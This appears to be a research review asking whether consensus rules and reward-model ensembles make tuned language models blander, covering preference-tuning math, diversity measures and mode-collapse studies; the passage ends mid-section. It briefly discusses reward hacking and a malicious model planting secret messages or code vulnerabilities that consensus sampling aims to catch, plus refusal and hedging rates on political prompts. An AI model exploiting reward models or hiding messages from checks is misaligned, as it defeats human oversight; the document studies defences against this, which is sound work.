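# Does agreement-based conservatism make aligned models blander and less diverse?

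## What agreement rules do and how blandness is measured

Some methods for making AI systems safer let a system say or do only what several judges accept. The judges can be language models, models that score answers, or people. An agreement rule is any rule that favours outputs that such judges agree on. Agreement-based conservatism means using an agreement rule for safety, so that a single dissenting judge can block an output.

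People worry that requiring models to agree leaves only the answer nobody objects to. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, gave 15 recent language models the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a glacier in 22 answers and a calligrapher in 20. If a developer required several models to all assign an answer high probability before a user sees it, the river would pass but the calligrapher probably would not. On a contested moral question, the answer that passes may be a paragraph about how thoughtful people differ. Whether requiring agreement has this effect depends on what the rule pools, where it takes the minimum, and what the system does when the models don't agree.

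### How preferences become probabilities

A language model can be treated here as a probability distribution over answers. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Each response is a sample from this distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

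Developers then reshape the distribution with human preferences. Raters see two answers to one prompt and pick the better, and developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score, to many such choices. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer *y* to answer *y′* depends only on the difference between their scores, *r*:

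P(*y* preferred to *y′*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*))))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means raters pick *y* 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

The last step trains the language model to earn high scores without straying too far from where it began. The starting point is the reference model, and the cost of leaving it is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Training maximises the average reward minus β times that divergence. As Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note, the best possible solution has a simple form:

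new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

For example, suppose the reference model answers with a river 60% of the time, and the reward model scores the river one point above every other answer. The river's share rises to 80% with β at 1, 92% with β at 0.5, and 99% with β at 0.25. Yet a one-point lead means only that 73 in 100 raters preferred the river. A fairly mild preference can therefore make the model give the same answer almost every time, even without an agreement rule. Anyone who blames agreement rules for bland or uniform output has to allow for this effect.

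### Three places to require agreement

A rule can act on the models' output probabilities. Suppose one model gives the river 0.7 and a thief 0.3, while another gives the river 0.6 and a glacier 0.4. The lowest probability either model gives is 0.6 for the river and zero for the thief and the glacier. The overlap is the sum of these lowest values over all answers, here 0.6. A system that samples only from the overlap can produce only the river. If the overlap is small, the system may have to abstain, either by giving no answer or by asking a person. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes consensus sampling, a method that uses output probabilities and includes abstention.

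A rule can also act on reward scores. Developers use an ensemble, which is several reward models that do the same job, and combine their scores pessimistically, meaning they score an uncertain option near the low end of its plausible values. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten reward models, eight of which score a suspect answer highly while two flag it. The average stays fairly high. Subtracting a penalty for the spread of the scores lowers it. Worst-case optimization trains on the lowest score that any model gives, so the answer's score comes from one of the two models that flagged it.

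These two kinds of rule treat an unusual answer differently. A minimum over probabilities penalizes rarity directly, since one model that would almost never write the calligrapher is enough to remove it. With a minimum over rewards, the calligrapher does well if every reward model scores it highly, and its rarity counts against it directly only through its low reference probability. Rarity may still lower its reward indirectly. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models which perform alike on familiar data often disagree on answers unlike their training data, and a strange metaphor is more likely than a river to be such an answer. Even with lower rewards for some answers, the system still responds, because the formula above spreads probability over all of them.

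The third place to require agreement is among people. A rule might allow only statements that every group in a population finds acceptable, or it might require training a model on the reward of whichever group is worst off. If one model in five disagrees with the rest, it may be faulty, but a person who does so may simply have different values.

Ordinary reward fitting already pools raters' preferences, and the result can favour inoffensive answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a reward model free to give any answer any score, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to a random alternative. Suppose 55 of 100 raters rank a sharp joke first, a safe joke second and a dull joke last, while the other 45 rank them safe, dull, sharp. The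 sharp joke beats either rival with 55% of raters, so its Borda score is 0.55. The safe joke gets 45% against the sharp one and 100% against the dull one, which averages to 0.725. The reward model therefore ranks the safe joke first without taking any minimum, although most raters prefer the sharp one. An agreement rule should therefore be judged by how much blandness it adds to that of ordinary reward fitting.

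Safety researchers want agreement rules because one sound member can block an error that the others make. The case is strongest for errors that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message in an image or a vulnerability planted in a long program. Kalai and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities that different models give an output, because a model that plants a message gives its own output a far higher probability than honest models do. Only some of the models have to be sound, and nobody needs to know which. Researchers have a similar hope for reward ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues give the example of an off-topic reply that one reward model scores well but the ensemble as a whole can mark down.

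The protection fails when the members share a mistake, since an error that all of them make looks like agreement. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their rule may discard a unique or better output, because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". They regard this drawback as inherent. But the loss of some answers does not show whether those that remain are vague, evasive or merely familiar.

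### Four outcomes and how to measure them

Complaints about "bland AI" run together at least four things: low diversity, blandness proper, hedging or abstention, and too much of the majority view.

Diversity is how much a model's answers to one prompt differ from each other, in wording or in meaning. The standard measure is entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Its exponential (with natural logarithms) is the effective number of answers. That number is 8 if eight metaphors are equally common and 1 if the same metaphor always comes up. To measure diversity of meaning rather than wording, researchers first cluster the answers. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) samples ten candidates, groups those that imply each other, adds up the probability in each group and computes the entropy over groups.

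The result depends a good deal on what counts as an answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the effective number of things their models compared time to was 6.23. But 132 of the 750 responses offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number fell to 1.86.

A popular shortcut, embedding similarity, needs even more care. It converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores how alike two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. A score above 0.8 is weaker evidence of sameness than it appears. Answers to unrelated prompts score about 0.11, but when Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, the median score was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs passed 0.8. Much of that similarity comes from answering the same question in the same style.

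Blandness is how generic or unspecific a single answer is, regardless of how much answers differ from one another. One can measure its opposite, specificity. A scoring guide in *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) checks for names of people, places and organisations, percentages, sums of money, dates and durations. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) instead estimates how many ideas a text contains relative to its length.

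Eisenstein and colleagues used a simpler statistic, the share of outputs that contain numbers. When they trained a summarising model for factual consistency, that share dropped quickly and the summaries got shorter. Omitting a figure avoids the risk of getting it wrong. The drop occurred with each individual reward model as well as with the ensemble, so agreement did not cause it, though the ensemble failed to prevent it. Counting numbers is a suitable measure for news summaries but not for poems.

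Hedging means qualifying an answer or avoiding commitment. *Jagged Judges* (2026) includes a five-point scale for it, from a direct argument without caveats (1) to a response whose position is hard to make out (5). Refusals should be counted separately because a model can refuse more than another and still hedge less. When *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) asked models for one side of political issues, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 3% of requests and volunteered opposing views or caveats in 42%, while Grok 4.3 declined 10% and volunteered them in 30%. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found no hedging in the coded refusals of 16 models. However, definitions differ. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) counts a response that discusses an issue without taking a position as a refusal, but other researchers might call it a hedge.

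The usual way to test whether a model over-represents the majority view is to compare its answer shares with a population's. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a small distance can hide the loss of a minority view. If people split 70%, 20% and 10% between three answers and the model splits 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten holds. They also point out that concentrated answers can be entirely right where people agree.

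The distance also doesn't distinguish a model that exaggerates the majority view from one that sides with the minority. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) put eight policy questions from Korean national surveys to GPT-6-sol. Without a persona to imitate, the model was unanimous or nearly so on six of them. On a question about climate strategy, it chose one position 1% of the time, while 70% of people chose it. They had set the model to give its most probable answer each time, which explains some of the unanimity but not why the model sided against most people.

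An invented example shows how the four measures can give different results. In it, 60% of a population answers "no" and 40% answers "yes" to the question "Is it wrong to eat meat?", and four systems reply as follows.

| Replies | Effective number of positions | Specific | Hedged | Distance from population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no", with facts and figures | 1 | Yes | No | 0.4 |
| Always "yes", with facts and figures | 1 | Yes | No | 0.6 |
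| "No" 60% of the time and "yes" 40%, in one vague sentence | 1.96 | No | No | 0 |
| Always both sides, with facts and figures, and no verdict | 1 | Yes | Yes | No verdict to compare |

Switching a system from always answering "no" to always answering "yes" doesn't change its diversity, but it replaces the majority view with the minority one. Only the system that matches the population exactly is bland.

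Real models show similar splits. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree or a cheese, and put each question to each model eight times. Claude Fable 5 named gouda all eight times, so its answers didn't vary, but they differed from the other models' usual cheese. In 18 of the 20 categories with human data, the models as a group concentrated on their top answer more than people did. For example, 95% of model answers for a tree were "oak", against 31% of people's. The reverse was true for countries. Two thirds of the people, all American students, named the United States, while the models named it only twice in 820 answers and gave a mix of answers that included Japan, France and Canada.

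Averages can hide such differences completely. Timoneda describes three systems that could all average 5 on a 0-to-10 scale of views about abortion: one that refuses every question, one that gives everybody the same balanced answer, and one that gives pro-choice answers to liberals and pro-life answers to conservatives. Two of these are close to systems in use. In Timoneda's experiment, GPT-5.5 moved towards each user's position on abortion, and Google's Gemma 4 took no position with anyone.

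## Diversity loss from ordinary preference tuning

Developers usually apply agreement rules to models that have already gone through preference tuning. The fair comparison for such a rule is therefore with a tuned model, not the more varied model that existed before tuning.

### How a 60% majority becomes 98% of answers

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that the standard method can turn this modest lead into near unanimity. The Bradley–Terry model reproduces the 60% when A's score leads B's by the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Training then multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), which gives

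new odds of A against B = reference odds × 1.5^(1/β)

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, and the reference model gives both answers equally often. At β = 1, the tuned model also gives answer A 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. At β = 0.1, the odds are raised to the tenth power, to about 58 to 1, and the model gives answer A 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. With an 80% majority and β = 0.1, the model gives the minority's answer about once in a million responses.

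The outcome still depends on the reference model. If it gives A only 1% of the time, the same training raises A to 37%, so the majority's favourite can remain the less common answer. The result also describes the best possible solution to the training problem, which real training may not reach. With more than two answers, the formula holds only if one set of scores can reproduce all the raters' choices, which isn't always possible when tastes conflict.

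The 98% comes from the training objective, so collecting more ratings does not lower it. A million raters who split 60 to 40 would produce the same figure as a thousand.

Whether exaggerating the majority preference is a fault depends on why raters disagree. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this may be random error. If so, exaggerating the majority removes mistakes. But if 40% of people really do want B, it deprives them of B. The exaggeration also affects choices that hardly anyone cares about. At β = 0.01, a 52% preference for one of two synonyms is enough to make the model use that word more than 99.9% of the time.

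One answer's lead over another in a reward model's scores doesn't have to reflect a real preference. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models tracked the average human rating less well when answers were similar in quality and when raters disagreed. A reward model can therefore score one answer above another that people like just as much, and a lead of 0.41 has the same effect on training whether it comes from the raters or from an error in the reward model.

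### Separate weights for variety and for the reference model

Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, which does two jobs with one setting. The divergence can be split into two parts:

KL divergence = cross-entropy − entropy

The cross-entropy measures how improbable the new model's answers are under the reference model, and the entropy measures how varied those answers are. Lowering β lets the model move further from its starting point, but it also weakens the entropy term, which is the only part of the objective that rewards variety.

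Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives each part its own weight. Training maximises the average reward plus α times the entropy minus β times the cross-entropy, and the best solution becomes

new probability ∝ (reference probability)^(β/α) × exp(reward / α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary tuning, while setting it to 1 preserves the raters' odds, weighted by the reference model's remaining influence.

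Raising β to 1 in ordinary tuning would also preserve the raters' odds, but it would keep the model close to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 10% of the time and 60% of raters prefer it. Ordinary tuning with β at 1 raises A to only 14%. Soft Preference Learning with α at 1 and β at 0.1 raises it to 55%, much closer to the raters' 60%.

Developers more often add variety after training by raising the temperature, which flattens the model's distribution over each next token. But one badly chosen token can ruin the rest of the answer. Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. They had tuned one model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and has the same best solution as training with one. Its stories repeatedly featured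 a Dr. Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, the names varied more, but some stories broke down into non-words and fragments of code. Soft Preference Learning, which instead flattens the distribution over whole answers, varied the doctors and relatives with much less damage to the text.

In a broader test, the researchers tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Across all nine pairings of three diversity measures with three quality measures, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature. On six of them, it beat every sampling method they tried. Variety also helped on the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions, where Soft Preference Learning outperformed DPO by 10% when given 128 attempts at each problem. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, because concentrating on the most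 likely approach helps when that approach usually works.

With this method, raising α increased variety but lowered quality. The best results lay somewhere between ordinary tuning and exactly reproducing the raters' split.

### Raters prefer familiar text

Majority amplification exaggerates whatever raters happen to prefer. Typicality bias is a reason to expect them to prefer the conventional answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from findings in psychology that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and tend to judge it more truthful. They model a rater's score as

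score = true quality + *w* × log(reference probability)

where a positive *w* means that raters reward an answer for being predictable.

To estimate *w*, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and computed how probable each answer was under two untuned models. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated *w* at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the other.

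In the training formula, this bias raises the reference probability to the power 1 + *w*/β, which is 6.7 when *w* is 0.57 and β is 0.1. If two metaphors are equally good but one starts out twice as likely as the other, it ends up about 100 times as likely. That number is only an illustration, because Zhang and colleagues measured predictability per token, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer. Also, even when answers are matched on correctness, the more predictable one may be clearer or better organised, which would give raters a good reason to find it more helpful.

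Still, typicality bias in human ratings can lead directly to mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few typical answers. Raters don't need to disagree for this to happen, because the bias can break ties between answers of equal merit. The winning answers aren't necessarily vague, since a familiar answer can be full of detail.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training, called verbalized sampling. The user asks the model for several answers with their probabilities, for instance five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. The most typical reply to such a request is a spread of jokes like the one the model learned before tuning, rather than the single most typical joke that a request for one joke would get. The method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 on poems, stories and jokes. On a four-point scale where 4 means very dissimilar, people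 rated pairs of jokes 1.83 on average when the jokes were requested one at a time and 3.01 when they came from verbalized sampling.

The probabilities may add little. A plain request for five jokes scored 2.93 in the same study. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. With GPT-4o and 50 answers per question, a plain list request reached 89.8% coverage on a set of simple questions, and adding probabilities to that request lowered coverage to 84.3%.

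Other changes of wording also make answers less repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their metaphor request on 12 topics, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers that a labelling model could assign to an idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. So tuned models can still produce much of what they no longer offer by default, and measurements based on one plain request understate that variety.

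### Which training stage removes the variety

Preference tuning usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate example answers. Either stage could narrow the model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that, in an early comparison, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied but made no meaningful difference to variety when models followed general instructions.

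*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity to preference optimization. Liu asked an already tuned model 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and repeated each question ten times. When a program grouped the answers by shared pairs of words, all ten fell into a single cluster of meaning on 40% of the questions. With grouping by embeddings, the figure was 79%.

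Liu traced the cause in a separate experiment, which followed a smaller model, Zephyr, through its training. The share of questions with a single cluster rose from 0% before tuning to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. DPO had a larger effect than SFT here, but the total increase was only a tenth of the lower headline figure. In Tulu-3, another model family, the share was only 0.5% at the end of training. It was much higher in Qwen3-14B, rising from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% in the tuned one, but that comparison doesn't separate the effects of the different tuning stages. Also, a single cluster on a factual question is not a loss if the answer is right.

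Counting only complete collapse misses partial narrowing. Zhang and colleagues measured the average difference between poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 and found that it fell steeply. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports a similar measurement for two versions of the open model Olmo 3, using embeddings of 16 answers per prompt across 15 tasks.

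| Model and task | Measure | Before tuning | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, factual questions (Liu) | Questions with a single cluster of answers | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Tulu-3 70B, poems (Zhang and colleagues) | Average difference in meaning | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | Diversity of meaning relative to the start | 100% | 38% | 34% |
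| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | Diversity of meaning relative to the start | 100% | 62% | 39% |

In Tulu-3, SFT removed more variety than DPO, although DPO halved what was left. In Olmo 3 Think, SFT caused nearly all the loss. Karouzos and colleagues link this to the training examples, which came from only two other models. The Instruct version learned from a broader mix and kept more variety through SFT, so DPO had more to remove. Its SFT stage started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered part of the lost diversity, which suggests that broader examples can reverse some of the loss.

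A third version of Olmo 3 skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. It kept 93% of the original diversity but was much less reliable, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers cannot fix the collapse by changing only how the model is used, because switching off the Think model's written reasoning did not restore variety. They did not try asking for several answers at once, so their result is compatible with the gains from verbalized sampling.

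Two studies seem to disagree about how SFT affects diversity. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families on stories that open with "Once upon a time". The stories became more varied with model size in the base models but less varied in the tuned ones. In the paper's own training runs, diversity fell as the number of SFT examples rose.

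Skobelev and colleagues found that SFT can move diversity in either direction. They fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Their measure was the chance that two of a model's answers match, divided by the chance that two people's answers match, so a value above 1 means the model is less varied than people. Three of the four models started with median values between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. On programming problems, the models' starting values ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1 from both directions.

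The two sets of results are consistent because the training data differed. SFT teaches a model to reproduce the variety in its examples. Skobelev and colleagues used answers from the population they wanted to match, whereas ordinary instruction data covers a narrower range of stories than the web does. A larger model, or one trained on more examples, copies that narrow range more closely.

An SFT model gets closer to the human level of diversity as it fits representative data better, but preference optimization would amplify majority preferences even with unlimited comparisons from a perfectly representative group of raters.

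### How much of the loss is the loss of wrong answers

A model that makes many different mistakes will score well on diversity. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all of a model's outputs and among only the correct ones. The drop that remains among the correct outputs is a loss of useful variety.

On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics. On two programming tests, 38% and under 10% remained, so most of the variety lost there had consisted of wrong programs.

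Others have argued more strongly for a smaller loss. Karouzos and colleagues report that Shypula and colleagues (2025) found preference-tuned models more diverse than others when only high-quality outputs are counted. They also cite Lake and colleagues (2025) for the view that the apparent collapse in diversity is largely quality control. Karouzos and colleagues' own figures suggest that this is true for some tasks but not others.

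The trade-off is harder to judge in creative writing, which has no correct answers. Both tuned versions of Olmo 3 lost 63% of their diversity on story prompts, yet a judging model chose their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The tuned models also used a wider range of words. On the same prompts, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judged by vocabulary alone, the stories would seem more varied after tuning.

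Diversity loss matters most for minority views on contested questions. The diversity of Olmo 3 Think's answers fell by 78% on PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects. But a second program, which checks whether statements contradict each other, still found many contradictions among the answers. The answers might still express several positions in similar wording, or the model might simply be inconsistent. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell which, and their measures don't show whose views disappeared.

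### Similarity between different companies' models

Models from different companies often give similar answers, so people who use different models may still see little variety. Jiang and colleagues gave models 100 open-ended requests and sampled 50 answers to each request from every model. Among the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a phone case shared whole phrases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

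These scores need the correction described earlier, because answers to the same prompt score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. Some convergence remains after the correction. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average. That number would be one if the models were completely distinct, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable.

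Nobody in this dispute has a good set of human answers to compare with the models' answers. Time as a river is among the oldest metaphors, so a model that keeps producing it may be reflecting human writing accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Fictional names show the same pattern, and they can be compared without embeddings. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories in four languages. With an ordinary prompt, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had a 7.3% chance of sharing a first name, and Elara and Elias were among the usual choices. Banning the most overused names made models concentrate on new ones and more than halved the share of names in the stories that real people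 have.

Not all of this can be attributed to preference tuning. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data and text generated by other models as possible causes, but they did not isolate any cause. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe one case in which others traced an open model's habit of writing about someone named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Because of this similarity, a rule that requires agreement will seldom abstain on prompts where the models tend to give the same answer. A group of models from different companies may also provide less independent judgement than its size suggests.

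### Confidence and hedging

Preference tuning tends to make a model more confident in its probabilities. Whether it hedges less in words depends on what raters reward.

Slocum and colleagues measured the first effect with multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They used the probability a model gave its chosen option as its confidence. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. DPO left a Mistral model less well calibrated than it had been after SFT, as expected from a method that turns modest preferences into near certainties. Soft Preference Learning with a higher weight on entropy made calibration better than before preference tuning, at similar accuracy.

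This overconfidence also makes repetition a poor sign of truth. Liu found that when all ten answers to a question fell into one cluster, comparing them did not help tell right answers from wrong ones, though the probabilities of individual tokens still helped a little. Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most frequent of 16 answers on TruthfulQA lowered accuracy, because the models kept repeating the misconception a question was designed to test.

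Majority amplification could make verbal caveats either rare or routine, depending on what a slight majority of raters prefers. Suppose raters compare a direct answer with one that admits uncertainty, and 60% prefer the direct one. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the tuned model will leave out the caveat 98% of the time. If 60% instead prefer the cautious answer, perhaps because the question is political, the model will include the caveat 98% of the time.

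Measurements of finished models cannot separate these possibilities. Claude Opus 4.7 added opposing views or caveats in response to 42% of one-sided political requests, but this was measured only after all training, with no earlier version of the model for comparison. Although Liu's own experiments show tuned models giving less varied answers, Liu also cites work by Yadkori and colleagues (2024) in which instruction tuning improved the confidence that models stated in words.

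## Ensembles of reward models and the lowest score

Preference tuning pushes a language model towards whatever its reward model scores highly, including answers that deserve a low score. As training goes on, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse by human standards. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models offers some protection, because an answer that exploits one model's mistake may still score badly with the others. How much this protection reduces variety depends partly on how developers combine the scores.

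### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

- Mean scoring takes the average of the reward models' scores.
- Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score.
- Variance-penalised scoring takes the average minus λ times the variance. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

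Mean scoring isn't conservative, since one mistaken high score still raises the average. Worst-case scoring uses the lowest score, so it overrates an answer only if every reward model does. Variance-penalised scoring lowers an answer's score whenever the reward models disagree, even if the outlier is high. With λ at 5, an answer that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0 gets 0.56, below an answer that scores 0.6 with all three reward models. Worst-case scoring would rate the two equally.

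These rules only make sense if the members' scores are comparable. The Bradley–Terry model fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so a reward model can add a constant to all its scores for that prompt without changing any prediction. If one member's scores are all far below the others', the lowest score always comes from that member, and the ensemble is no better than a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding an extra training term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

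Raw scores can differ greatly between reward models trained on the same data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports variances between 3 and 14 among ten such models. Some of that spread may come from added constants, which don't affect which answer scores higher.

### One formula that joins the rules

Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are special cases or approximations of a single formula:

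effective reward = −β log(average of exp(−*r*/β))

The formula first turns each score *r* into exp(−*r*/β), which is large when the score is low. It then averages these numbers over the reward models, and the logarithm and the factor −β convert the result back to the scale of the original scores. When β is small, the lowest score dominates the average. The effective reward therefore approaches the lowest score as β approaches zero, and it approaches the mean score as β becomes very large.

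The formula comes from an imagined game in which an adversary chooses how much weight to give each reward model. The adversary tries to minimize the weighted average score plus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between its weights and equal weights. The effective reward is the lowest total it can reach. With a tiny β, the adversary can put nearly all the weight on the reward model with the lowest score, and as β grows, it has to keep the weights closer and closer to equal.

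If the scores follow a bell curve, the effective reward is exactly their mean minus 1/(2β) times their variance. This is variance-penalised scoring with λ set to 1/(2β). Developers normally tune λ separately, but here the KL penalty determines it, because Hahami and colleagues use the same β to limit both the adversary and how far the language model moves. They note that developers could set the two limits separately.

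In the training formula from earlier, a single reward model multiplies an answer's reference probability by exp(*r*/β). Several reward models give several such factors, and the rules differ in how they combine them. Mean scoring takes their geometric mean, the joint formula takes their harmonic mean, and worst-case scoring takes the smallest factor. A harmonic mean is never larger than a geometric mean, and one small factor lowers it sharply.

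Hahami and colleagues offer theory without experiments, and the theory is hard to apply to small ensembles. With five reward models, the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%. They still recommend the variance-penalised version as the default for ensembles of this size, because estimates of the distribution's finer shape from so few scores are even less reliable.

### A bold answer and a generic one

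Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one generic and one bold, and the reference model gives each half the time. Three reward models each score the generic answer 0.6. Two of them score the bold answer 1.0, and the third scores it 0.3. With β at 0.2, the best solution to the training problem depends on the rule for combining the scores, as follows.

| Rule | Combined score of the bold answer | Share of bold answers | Effective number of answers |
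|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.77 | 70% | 1.85 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.71 | 64% | 1.93 |
| Joint formula | 0.51 | 39% | 1.95 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 2.5 | 0.49 | 37% | 1.93 |
| Lowest score | 0.30 | 18% | 1.61 |

Under the joint formula, the adversary puts 94% of the weight on the reward model that gives the bold answer a low score. That lowers the weighted average to 0.34, and the penalty on the adversary adds 0.17, for a total of 0.51.

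The bold answer becomes steadily rarer as the rules get more conservative, but diversity rises and then falls. Under the mean, most outputs are the bold answer. The joint formula brings the two answers closer to an even split, and under the lowest score most outputs are the generic answer. A more conservative rule can therefore increase diversity if the less conservative one would have let a disputed answer dominate.

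The choice of rule matters more when β is lower. At β = 0.1, the bold answer's share is 84% under the mean, 13% under the joint formula and 5% under the lowest score. With λ at 1/(2β), which is now 5, the variance penalty reduces the bold answer's combined score to 0.22, lower than the score from any reward model. Hahami and colleagues warn about this case, since no weighted average of the actual scores could be that low.

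The lowest-score rule penalises answers on which the reward models disagree, whether those answers are bold or generic. If the three models had agreed on the bold answer and split over the generic one, the rule would have given the bold answer 82%. It produces blandness only if reward models agree most about bland text.

The reward models also have to agree that the bland text is good. A vague answer that all three score at 0.2 would lose to the bold answer even under the lowest score, because the bold answer's lowest score is 0.3. The bold answer would then appear 62% of the time.

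We might expect the pattern critics fear, because reward models tend to disagree more about unusual answers and typicality bias favours familiar ones. But if the models in an ensemble have learned from many comparisons between helpful and evasive answers, they may all reliably give evasive answers lower scores. Experiments are needed to determine how these tendencies balance out.

### Early evidence that conservative scoring works

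Coste and colleagues tested whether conservative scoring prevents overoptimization. They replaced human raters with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, so that they had a known standard of quality. It labelled pairs of answers to everyday instructions, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. Each ensemble usually had five of these smaller models, trained on the same data but in different orders and from different random starting settings. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

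They then optimized a language model with 1.4 billion parameters in two ways. The first, best-of-*n* sampling, draws *n* answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. They drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The second, PPO, is a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which they used to train the model on the scores.

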